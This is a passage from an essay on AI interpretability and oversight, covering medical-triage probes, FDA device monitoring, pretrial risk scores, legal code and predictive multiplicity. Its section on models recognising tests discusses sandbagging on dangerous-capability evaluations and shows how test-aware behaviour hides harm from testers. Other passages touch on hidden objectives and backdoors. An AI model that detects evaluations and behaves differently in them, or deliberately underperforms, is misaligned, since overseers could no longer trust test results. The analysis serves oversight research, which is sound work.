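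Two facts also cast doubt on the 98.2%. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell written cases from real messages would score about 83%. The probe also reached 96% at the first of the model's 28 layers, before the model had done much processing. Much of the signal may therefore come from the wording of the cases rather than from anything the model computed about them.

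The experiments on correction support Konrad and colleagues better than the 53 points do. Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using a model's internals to fix its mistakes while it ran:

- Steerling-8B is a language model that routes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. Adjusting the concepts linked to hazards fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Adjusting random concepts did about as well.
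- In Qwen, a sparse autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Turning up the top 20 changed no answers at all. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change.
- Pushing Qwen's internal activity at one layer towards the pattern typical of correct detections fixed 6 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 6 of 65 correct detections. At the strongest setting it fixed 16 and spoiled 5.
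- The most successful method pushed along a similar direction at a different layer, with greater force. It fixed 19 of the 79 and spoiled 4 of the 65, which still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

The researchers tested two small models on one task and trained the autoencoder on only these 400 cases. They did not try retraining the models, which might work better. They also point out that a probe could serve as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a human reviewer. If that worked on new patients, a hospital could catch many missed hazards without altering the model. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that finding information inside a model does not give people control over what it does, but much weaker evidence that such information is useless to an overseer.

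### How closely anyone watches medical AI

The other figure, on monitoring, comes from a 2024 review that Konrad and colleagues cite, which covered 692 AI medical devices that the FDA had approved. Only 62 of the device documents, or 9.0%, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning a study planned in advance to follow a device once it is on sale. The reviewers worked from the summaries that the FDA publishes after approving a device.

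Later descriptions of this figure have changed its meaning. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that only 9% of the tools "include a post-deployment surveillance plan", but a plan is less than a study. Konrad and colleagues give the original version in one place and something close to the later one in another. The 9% describes public summaries, which may leave out monitoring that a manufacturer does carry out, so it cannot show that the other 91% of devices go unmonitored.

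A newer count avoids some of this ambiguity by looking for trials. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that the FDA requires manufacturers to report problems and keeps a database of adverse events, so missing publications do not prove poor oversight. But without publications, doctors and patients cannot judge for themselves whether a device helps.

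Medicine both supports and complicates Konrad and colleagues' argument. It is one of their main examples of institutions that authorise systems without fully understanding them, but the outside checks that are supposed to make this safe are often weak. Abulibdeh and colleagues mention the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals used. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Researchers found this by comparing alerts with diagnoses, without tracing how the model computed its scores, but hospitals were already using it by then.

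### Surgeons, judges and loan officers

Hospitals and licensing boards let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work. They rely on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, malpractice suits and the power to take a licence away. Konrad and colleagues regard this as the normal way societies govern expertise they cannot see into. They think that requiring an explanation of how an AI system works internally applies a different standard, not a stricter version of the usual one.

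Zerilli and colleagues had already argued that critics hold algorithms to a double standard. People can give reasons for their decisions, but they often come up with reasons afterwards that do not match what drove the choice. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors, even when both try to be impartial. A judge who lists the factors behind a sentence still cannot say how their brain weighed them. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithmic decisions should come with the kind of reasons we accept from people. An insurer might tell a driver which facts raised the premium its model set, or that doing 10% or less of their driving at night would have earned the cheapest rate. These would usually be post-hoc explanations, so Rudin's objection that they may be unfaithful applies to them, though Zerilli and colleagues would answer that it applies to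 judges' explanations too.

One objection is that we can question people and hold them to their answers. The psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs and asked for reasons. Most participants did not notice the swap and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. This seems to support Zerilli and colleagues, but in a follow-up, participants who chose again tended to pick the face they had defended. Their reasons helped to predict their later choices, even though they were not true of the original one.

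A loan officer who tells an applicant that a short job history was the reason for a refusal has reason to apply the same rule to the next applicant, because they will face complaints if they don't. If a bank uses a neural network and explains a refusal with a simple formula fitted to it afterward, the formula doesn't constrain the network's next estimate. The bank would have to check separately that the formula still held.

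In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as machines, but thinks their opacity conceals less. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so the hidden parts of different people's judgement are similar. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue whatever goals their makers set. A model may therefore discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for, unlike an official who is racist in familiar ways. Hill also considers the extreme fear that an AI system might destroy humanity in pursuing its instructions, which no human decision-maker would do.

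This is a good reason not to carry over trust from people to machines, but it is less clearly a reason to require that AI be interpretable. Hill says that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time. Monitoring can provide some of that familiarity for a fixed model with a narrow job, such as the bank's network, which can only output a number between 0 and 1. It can provide little for a general-purpose model that its developer replaces every few months.

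Software also differs from human decision-makers in scale. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that scale matters in itself, since a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country, and high stakes call for high standards whoever decides. But most human decisions affect far fewer people. If one of a bank's 500 loan officers penalises career breaks, that officer judges only about one applicant in 500, and comparison with the other officers' decisions reveals the pattern. A network with the same fault applies it to every applicant. However, the bank can look for the fault by running 10,000 invented applications through the network overnight, which it could never do with a loan officer. Scale is therefore a strong reason to test software more heavily than staff, but only an indirect reason to read its weights.

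The analogy is weakest when something has to be repaired. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down. To prevent a repeat, engineers needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which they could not have learned from a record of outcomes. Because we can redesign software but not a surgeon, it is reasonable to expect more knowledge of how software works. But the engineers needed to know about a choice the designers had made, and Kroll says outsiders can demand that kind of knowledge about any system. The crash does not show that an overseer must also understand what a neural network learned by itself.

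### Interpretability as a means

In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) questions whether there is a black-box problem at all. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is hard to say whether a given technique provides it. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, so insisting on it mistakes one possible solution for the problem.

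Suppose a regulator suspects that the bank's network treats women unfairly. It can test for this directly by comparing approval rates and errors for men and women with similar finances, or by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. A map of the network might help explain an unfair pattern, but the regulator wouldn't need one to order the bank to stop using the network.

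Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of *Against Interpretability*, it would be odd to ask someone why they gave an answer and be told how their neurons were firing. Similarly, a complete and true account of how 30,100 weights led to a refusal would not establish whether the refusal was fair.

The argument works well when overseers have another way to get what they want. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept, and the other ways work poorly for at least one goal. More tests may not show an overseer whether a model would behave differently when nobody was testing it.

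### When models recognise a test

All the outside checks described so far depend on a system behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. The bank's network does, because it performs the same arithmetic whether an auditor or an applicant supplies the numbers, but this isn't safe to assume of frontier models. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues, made up of transcripts from both tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Needham and colleagues concluded that large language models often detect when they are being evaluated.

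A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. But other researchers have shown that people can prompt or train language models to do worse on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities while doing normally in others. If a model recognised a test and deliberately did worse in it, the results could badly mislead an overseer.

Suppose a model would do something harmful in one real conversation out of 100. If it behaves the same way in tests, about 300 test conversations give a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. But suppose the model detects 90% of tests and behaves well in those. The harm will then appear in one test out of 1,000, so the tester needs about 3,000 conversations for the same chance of seeing it. If the model detects every test and behaves well in all of them, running more tests will not reveal the harm.

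*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, concludes that such tests cannot support some of the claims that governments now want companies to prove. These include claims that a model has no hidden objectives, that it will resist the early steps towards a loss of human control, and that its most dangerous abilities stay within known limits. The paper applies this conclusion only to the gravest risks, and says that interpretability alone is unlikely to fill the gap soon.

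Konrad and colleagues largely concede the point. They accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that evidence from inspection is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. But they deny that such evidence is a suitable condition for every deployment. Their concession means that the first half of their thesis holds only where outputs can be checked reliably.

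Monitoring a system after release shows how it behaves in real use. For a loan model, that is often good enough, because a bank can notice a run of bad decisions and compensate people. For the harms *Position* warns about, waiting for the first real failure may allow too much damage. People can also be poor monitors. Konrad and colleagues cite research by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that training models on human feedback can make the models' wrong answers more convincing to the people checking them.

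Rost distinguishes systems that react to inspection from systems that do not, and suggests, as a hypothesis for later research, that this difference, rather than capability, determines whether a system can be governed through disclosure. If so, disclosure should still work for a very powerful protein-folding program or climate model, but not for a moderately capable system that responds strategically to oversight. On this view, the premise that overseers must understand a system's mechanism is wrong for most of the scoring systems that banks and agencies use, but much closer to right for frontier models.

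### What interpretability can verify so far

People may need to see inside a model and still be unable to do it well. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to interpretability research, and several of them work in the field. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, they think that nobody can fully establish what a model is aiming at without interpretability, but they also report growing concern that much of the research has had little practical effect.

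Looking inside AI models has helped people find or fix problems in some cases. Developers have used knowledge of how networks store facts to change particular facts by editing a model's weights, without retraining it. Researchers have traced errors back to mislabelled training examples. Others have worked on internal representations to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In 2025, Anthropic examined a Claude model's internal activity as part of a safety audit.

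The limits matter more to an overseer who has to sign off on a release:

- Many studies use small models or simple tasks. Researchers often analyse how a model predicts a single next word, although users ask for whole answers, and the results may not carry over.
- Simpler methods are often better at changing behaviour. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and further training often beat techniques based on interpretability.
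- Most methods require access to a model's weights and internal activity, which companies usually keep private for the most powerful models.
- The field has no agreed standard of success, which makes it hard for a regulator to say what a company's scan should have to show.

Interpretability is also much better at suggesting that something is present than at showing it is absent. The probe in the triage experiment worked because doctors had labelled 400 cases for it to learn from. Nobody has a comparable set of labelled examples of real hidden objectives in frontier models, so researchers practise on flaws they have planted. If Amodei is right that researchers have found only a small fraction of the concepts in a large model, an inspector who finds no sign of deception in that fraction has learned little about the rest.

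A feature that looks relevant may not influence what a model does. Basu and colleagues linked 3,695 features to hazards, but turning up the top 20 had no effect on Qwen's answers. An inspector who found a feature associated with deception would still have to show that it influenced the model's behavior. Until then, the finding could justify delaying a release for investigation. A scan that found nothing would not be enough to justify approving a release.

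## How the meaning of a readable system varies

Nobody needs to scan the bank's loan score, because its whole decision logic fits in a three-line table. But people still have to decide what its inputs refer to, what the points should predict and what staff should do with the total. If the score puts a law or policy into practice, they also have to choose one reading of it. Each of these decisions can change who gets a loan, a place in a hospital programme or release from jail, even when every rule is public.

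### What counts as a missed payment

An applicant has held the current job for three years, has high debt, and paid one credit-card bill 45 days late last year. The score gives 10 points for no missed payments in the past 24 months, but the table does not define "missed", so a clerk who follows it correctly could approve or refuse the loan, depending on the bank's definition. If the bank treats a payment as missed after 60 days, the applicant scores 6 + 10 + 0 = 16 and gets the loan. If the limit is 30 days, the applicant scores 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 and the bank refuses.

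The line about debt is just as ambiguous, because "income" could mean income before or after tax. An applicant who earns $3,000 a month before tax and $2,250 after tax might pay $900 a month towards debts. That is 30% of income before tax but 40% of income after tax, so the applicant gets the 5 points for debt below a third of income only if the bank counts income before tax. With two years in the job and a clean payment record, the applicant's total is 19 with those points and 14 without them.

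Such definitions are often not part of the system that people inspect. The bank might buy its payment records from a credit bureau. If the bureau began to record payments as missed after 30 days instead of 60, the bank would refuse more people, but an auditor who compared this year's table with last year's would find no difference.

Public agencies face the same problem. With the benefits rule that Rystrøm and colleagues imagined, the harm to women on maternity leave depends on whether the agency's records count leave as unemployment, and nobody can tell from the rule whether they do.

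A real example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points score that many American courts use when deciding whether to release people before trial. According to *How the PSA Works*, from the pretrial reform project APPR, the PSA uses nine factors to estimate how likely someone is to miss court, to be arrested again or to be arrested for a violent crime. Courts have to decide which charges count as violent, and places differ on this, according to the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Review July 2017 to March 2022*. Bernalillo County counts all arson. Two people in different places with the same record and the same arson charge may therefore get different results from the same formula.

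### Cost as a stand-in for need

A statistician who derives a score from data has to choose a target variable, the measurable quantity that the score should predict. The best-known case of a poor choice is in a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined its scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and had 26% more chronic conditions at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for extra care.

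The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Their lower costs therefore made them look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

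A readable model with the same target would have the same fault. Suppose a hospital predicts next year's cost with one line of arithmetic:

predicted cost = $2,000 + 0.8 × last year's cost

A hospital predicts each patient's cost of care as $2,000 plus 80% of last year's cost, and offers extra care to anyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000. Two patients have the same four chronic conditions. One lives near a clinic and used $10,000 of care last year, so the formula predicts $2,000 + $8,000 = $10,000 and the hospital offers extra care. The other couldn't get appointments and used only $8,000 of care, so the formula predicts $2,000 + $6,400 = $8,400 and the hospital doesn't offer it. Anyone can follow the formula, and it may predict cost very well.

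A careful reader might suspect a flaw in a formula that measures need by past spending. To confirm it, the reader would need to know how ill the two patients were, which the formula does not include. Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw by comparing the algorithm's scores with health records, without having to trace how it computed them. They did need to know that the algorithm's target was cost, but a developer can disclose the target of any kind of model.

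They also showed how much the choice of target matters by training models on the same data to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the algorithm's developer to try a target that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

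In October 2019, New York's health and insurance regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, to stop using the algorithm or show that it did not discriminate. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, published by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2021, advises organisations to write down what each algorithm should ideally predict and compare this with what it does predict. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule that required hospitals and insurers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Checking whether race was an input would not have revealed the fault in the cost algorithm.

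A bad target rarely has a simple replacement. A count of chronic conditions also depends on who has seen a doctor and been diagnosed. Amsterdam's welfare model was readable, but the city still had to decide what made an application worth investigating.

### One score, several decision tables

A total of 16 on the loan score means "approve" only because the bank set the pass mark at 15. Another bank could copy the table and offer people with 16 points a smaller loan, or have a loan officer review their cases. A system's operational meaning is an organisation's working understanding of what the system is for, what its outputs signify and how much they should count. Two organisations can use the same formula and differ on all three.

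The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and flags a raised risk of violence. Its developers built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 places, according to *The Public Safety Assessment, Preventive Detention, and Rebuttable Presumptions in Bernalillo County* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and colleagues, 2021). The formula is public, but each place draws up its own table to turn the two ratings into a recommendation, so the same ratings can lead to different recommendations in different places.

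For a defendant with a 4 on both scales and no violence flag, the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* assigns level 4 of 5 and recommends release under intensive supervision, with two meetings and two phone calls a month. In California, the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, published by Calaveras County's Superior Court and probation department, puts the same defendant at the lowest of three levels, with reminders of court dates and only the conditions state law requires.

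The tables also disagree about defendants who score 6 for missing court. New Orleans recommends a detention hearing for all of them, while Calaveras recommends release with phone check-ins, a monthly office visit and conditions to suit the case. The Calaveras table also gives people with this score a 65% likelihood of appearing. A judge may well react differently to that figure than to "Risk Level 5". APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises courts to present the scores as chances of success and never to include detention in the table.

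In Bernalillo County, 25 combinations of ratings lead to six recommendations. The most severe is to detain the defendant if the constitution allows it and otherwise to release them with maximum conditions. Ferguson and colleagues found that this recommendation applied to 23.8% of 23,345 felony cases. A violent charge does not raise either rating, so a judge who took the ratings as a measure of how serious the case was would be badly wrong. The mildest recommendation, release without supervision, applied to 32.1% of violent cases and only 15.3% of non-violent ones.

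Places also differ in how much a score counts. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* (Lowder, Kamara and Kent, 2023) compared the tables of 29 Indiana counties that used the same risk tool and found that they generally gave more weight to the charge than to the risk score. Allowing for how often judges follow such tables, it estimates that the score explains between 20% and 36% of the variation in decisions. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix*, higher scores typically bring closer monitoring only where a place has the resources for it.

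A rating may predict better in some places than in others. Policy Research Associates (2025) found that the scale for missing court predicted poorly in Pennington County, South Dakota, and showed racial and gender bias, and recommended that the county not use it to set release conditions. By contrast, Ferguson and colleagues report that a validation study found the PSA predictive in Bernalillo County.

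Some of this variation is deliberate. A county with a good reminder service has less reason to hold people who might forget a court date, and voters in different places may accept different risks. But a regulator who approved the PSA's formula would have determined very little about what happens to a defendant.

Sociologists of technology use the term "interpretive flexibility" for the idea that a technology has no fixed meaning and different groups interpret it differently. Often one group's interpretation eventually prevails. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to transparency in generative AI. They surveyed 250 users, 94 people who build AI products, and 56 people who work on AI policy.

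The results only partly support the idea. The groups largely agreed on what transparency is for, and every group ranked protecting privacy near the top. They differed more over whether they were getting it. Only 28% of users thought current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. One reason may be that only 29% of users knew about system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its limits, while 73% of builders did.

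The information people wanted also changed with the situation. In a low-stakes example, 12% of users chose information about a tool's proper uses and limits as one of the three most useful features, compared with 44% when the example was a health question. Smith and colleagues asked about generative AI tools, not points scores, and recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts. Still, if the same person needs different information in different situations, a single document or table of points will not serve everyone who has to rely on it.

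### Turning law into code

The meaning of a rule can also shift when somebody writes it as a program, even if the rule looks as simple as a speed limit. In an experiment described in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits, using the same record of one car's speed. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

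The law did not specify when one offence ended and the next began. If a sensor takes a reading every second, five minutes of speeding could be one offence or 300. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin above the limit. Hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to that speed, so a program with no margin would punish someone who was trying to comply. Almost all the programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs.

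Bringing in lawyers may not solve the problem. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, gave 15 teams the same extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to build a tool that would tell the public how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the tools gave wrong advice and made the law stricter than it is, even when a law student had helped. The participants did not notice the errors in their tools.

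These were students working on a short project, but experienced staff have trouble too. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for statutes, describes interviews in a French administration. Lawyers there write a detailed specification of what the law requires, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. The specification is often ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what they meant.

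In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) measured how often different versions of the same law disagree. They asked nine language models to turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. They then matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. For each pair of trees, a program searched for every combination of answers that would make the two trees give different results.

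One of the provisions was the part of the EU's AI Act that bans certain uses of AI, including some systems that infer people's race from biometric data such as the shape of their faces. It has an exception that mentions law enforcement. Let L mean that the system is for law enforcement and D mean that it works on lawfully acquired data. The two readings are:

- Reading A: the exception applies if L is true.
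- Reading B: the exception applies if L and D are both true.

They give different answers only when L is true and D is false. Vernie and Grabmair turned a case like this into a story about a company that sells such a system to the police. Four models' versions of the law banned the system, and four allowed it.

Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, about half gave different answers on at least one case. How closely their structures matched was almost unrelated to how many cases they differed on. The models saw only the text of each provision, without the guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult, so careful human teams might agree more often. But people also disagree about how to read the exception in the AI Act, with civil society groups interpreting it differently from the European Commission's guidelines.

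Choices like these have affected who holds public office. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) examines Italy's 2022 general election, where the electoral law did not fully specify how to allocate seats. Different ways of implementing the law would have elected different people, whom the paper names. It also describes a council election in New South Wales, Australia, where the law was unclear about which transfer of votes was the "last" when several candidates won at once. The official specification contradicted itself, and the certified software followed the defective reading, which changed the result.

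### Rules that make no sense to their readers

People can also agree on what a rule means without knowing why it should be there. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are too numerous or complex for a person to follow, and nonintuitive when a person can follow the rules but cannot make sense of their connection to the outcome.

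Suppose the bank's records show that people who apply before noon repay more often, so a statistician adds 3 points to the score of anyone who does. An applicant with a clean payment record, one year in the job and high debt has 12 points without the addition. The bank would approve their loan at 11 in the morning, when they score 15, but refuse it at one in the afternoon. Any clerk can apply the rule, but nobody knows whether it reflects organised habits, working hours or a coincidence in the data, so nobody can say whether it is fair to use.

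Selbst and Barocas point out that explanations usually help because they let people judge a rule by intuition. In Kroll's example of the well-dressed borrowers, most readers can see at once why clothes are a poor reason to lend. Intuition helps much less with the noon rule, and even a plausible story about early risers may be false.

For this reason, Selbst and Barocas want developers to document why they built a model as they did, including their choices of targets and data. This record would show whether anyone had checked the noon rule on new borrowers or asked whom it put at a disadvantage, though it would not make the rule intuitive. The points table contains none of this information, and a bank could keep the same record for a neural network.

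### Instructions in plain language

Chatbot developers write some of their rules in ordinary English in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a language model receives with each user's message. One such instruction might be to avoid discussing real public figures. Anyone who gets hold of the prompt can read it, which makes it attractive to regulators. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers to see what researchers think such instructions can achieve.

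The papers contradict one another. Some report that system prompts make unsafe answers less common or let a company adapt a model without retraining it. Others find that models lose track of instructions in long conversations, enforce some rules more than others, and sometimes follow a low-priority instruction more reliably than a high-priority one. Changing the order of the instructions can also change the results. Neumann and colleagues collected claims from the papers but ran no tests of their own, so their review cannot settle which findings hold for a particular model, though it does give reason not to assume that a model will follow its prompt.

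Some policies come close to assuming that a system prompt shows how a model will behave. A US executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral, and lets vendors offer the system prompt as evidence. Neumann and colleagues note that the guidance issued that December does not clearly require anyone to test whether the prompt has the intended effect. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, because evaluators receive the prompt and can compare it with the model's behaviour. But it does not require a log of changes, even though a company can rewrite a prompt in minutes. It also does not account for the instructions that the model's developer, the company that builds the product and the user may each add, often without seeing one another's.

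Neumann and colleagues use the term "compliance illusion" for the danger that people stop checking what a system does because its prompt seems to satisfy a rule. Defenders of the opacity claim could fairly cite this as evidence. A computer running the loan score will award exactly the points in the table, whereas a system prompt, though readable, only asks for behavior from a model whose workings nobody can read. If overseers could see how the model processed the request, they might be able to predict when it would fail. Even then, somebody would have to decide what "neutral" requires when a user asks about abortion or a disputed border.

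### Are shifting meanings easier to catch in a readable system?

People who favour interpretable systems can accept all these examples and reply that a hidden rule is worse, because its meaning can shift just as much and nobody can see which part to dispute. A refused applicant who has the points table can at least ask what "missed" means. An applicant refused by the neural network, which uses 200 facts, would not know whether the late payment had mattered.

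With the readable score, the applicant can also work out whom the definition affects. For someone who paid 45 days late, nine of the 12 combinations of job tenure and debt lead to approval under the 60-day definition, but only one does under the 30-day definition, so the choice of definition decides the outcome in the other eight. The bank could run past applicants through its network under both definitions and count the changed decisions, but it would learn only about the cases it tried, and outsiders could not run this test without the bank's help.

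*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes an attempt to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. A readable model contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk. Doctors realised that patients with asthma had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had relied on the rule to send low-risk patients home, some patients with asthma could have died. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, without anyone noticing.

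Readable versions of the law also allow useful comparisons. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that a version of France's family benefits written in Catala matched the official calculator and revealed a rule that another tool, OpenFisca, had left out. Vernie and Grabmair could trace the split over the AI Act to a single clause because each version set out its conditions one by one. The researchers who ran the speeding experiment recommended keeping the code of automated enforcement systems open to examination for much the same reason.

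But comparing versions reveals only the points on which they differ. In another of Vernie and Grabmair's cases, about an unfair clause in a gym contract, one model's version gave a different answer from two others, which exposed a mistake in it. That version shared a second mistake with one of the others, and the comparison could not reveal it. Escher and colleagues' teams could read every line of their own tools and still missed the errors, because they did not know enough about how the law works in practice. The doctors who caught the asthma rule might have taken the rule for a discovery if they had not known what happened to asthma patients on arrival.

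Reading a formula helps least with understanding its target and outputs. The one-line health formula does not show that the second patient could not get appointments. The PSA's formula does not show what a score of 4 leads to in New Orleans or Calaveras, and people can compare the two places only because both published their decision tables. Finding that one of the scales predicted poorly in Pennington County required data on local defendants.

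The reply is therefore right about the rules, and about the inputs when their definitions are also available. A bank that wanted applicants to be able to dispute its score would have to publish the table and also state whether "missed" means 30 days or 60, whether income is before or after tax, what the points are supposed to predict, and what happens to people just below the pass mark. It could publish nearly all of these details for the neural network as well.

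## When many readable models fit equally well

Suppose the bank publishes its points table and defines every term in it. The statistician who derived the points might still have arrived at a different table, equally short and accurate, that would have refused other people. Model multiplicity means that many models are about equally accurate but treat individuals differently. Nobody can detect it by reading the published table, because the table shows only the model the bank chose.

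### Ten applicants and three rules

Suppose the bank wants a single yes-or-no rule for small loans and tests three possible rules on ten past applicants. It lent to all ten, so it knows who repaid. Rule A approves people with no missed payments in the past 24 months, rule B approves people with debt below a third of income, and rule C approves people with at least three years in their current job.

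| Applicant | Repaid? | Rule A (payments) | Rule B (debt) | Rule C (job) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | No | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3 | Yes | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 4 | No | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| 5 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 6 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 7 and 8 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 9 and 10 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

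Of the ten applicants, rule A is wrong about 1 and 2, rule B about 3 and 4, and rule C about 5 and 6. Each rule is 80% accurate, so the bank can't use accuracy to choose between them. If it picks rule A, it refuses applicant 1, who would have got the loan under rule B or rule C.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure how much such a choice matters. Let H be all the models a developer is willing to consider, and let L(h) be the share of past cases that model h gets wrong. The developer has a baseline model h₀, usually the most accurate one, and a tolerance ε for slightly worse models. The near-best set R then contains every h in H with

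L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε

Researchers often call this the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of the same crime. Ambiguity is the share of people whose outcome at least one model in the set would change. Discrepancy is the largest share whose outcomes any single model in the set would change. For n people x₁ to xₙ, where 1[…] equals 1 if the two models disagree about a person and 0 if they agree:

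ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in R of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

With rule A as the baseline and ε set to 0, switching to rule B changes the outcome for applicants 1, 2, 3 and 4, and switching to rule C changes it for 1, 2, 5 and 6. Each switch affects four of the ten applicants, so discrepancy is 0.4. Together the two switches affect applicants 1 to 6, so ambiguity is 0.6.

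No set of rules that are each wrong about 20% of people could have a higher discrepancy. Two yes-or-no models disagree about someone only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Discrepancy is therefore at most 2L(h₀) + ε, which here is 2 × 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. The three rules reach this limit because no two of them are wrong about the same person. The limit is lower when the baseline is more accurate. If rule A were wrong about only 5% of people, switching to an equally accurate rule could change at most 10% of outcomes.

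### How often the choice matters

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity in eight sets of American criminal justice data, using models that add up weighted points. On the data ProPublica had used to study COMPAS, their best model wrongly predicted whether people would be rearrested in 32.7% of cases. Among models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, they found one that changed 17% of the predictions. The theoretical limit was 66.4%, so the two models shared many of their mistakes. Still, ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction changed under at least one of these models, was 44%. Across the eight datasets, it ranged from 4% to 53%.

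The competing scores could assign quite different points for the same trait. One added 0.5 points for being 25 or younger and another added 10.3. Both had the same error rate, but they gave opposite predictions for one of the defendants.

These figures come from deliberately searching for models that would change people's predictions. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 models with a standard method, varying only its settings, ambiguity fell to 10% and discrepancy to 7%. The higher ambiguity from the search measures how many defendants could point to a defensible model that would have treated them differently, while the 10% is closer to how often a developer using the standard method would have produced such a model.

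Ordinary training can produce much more disagreement if the data also vary. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues studied small decision trees on the COMPAS data. They listed every near-best tree using a method from *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022). There were over two million, with an ambiguity of 52%. Just 500 trees trained on resampled data with varied settings had an ambiguity of 48%.

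The best evidence on the other side comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of about 17,500 releases to build readable points scores that might replace it. They collected 78 scores that performed within 1% of the best they had found. The weights varied a lot, but on average two scores agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements were over people close to the cut-off.

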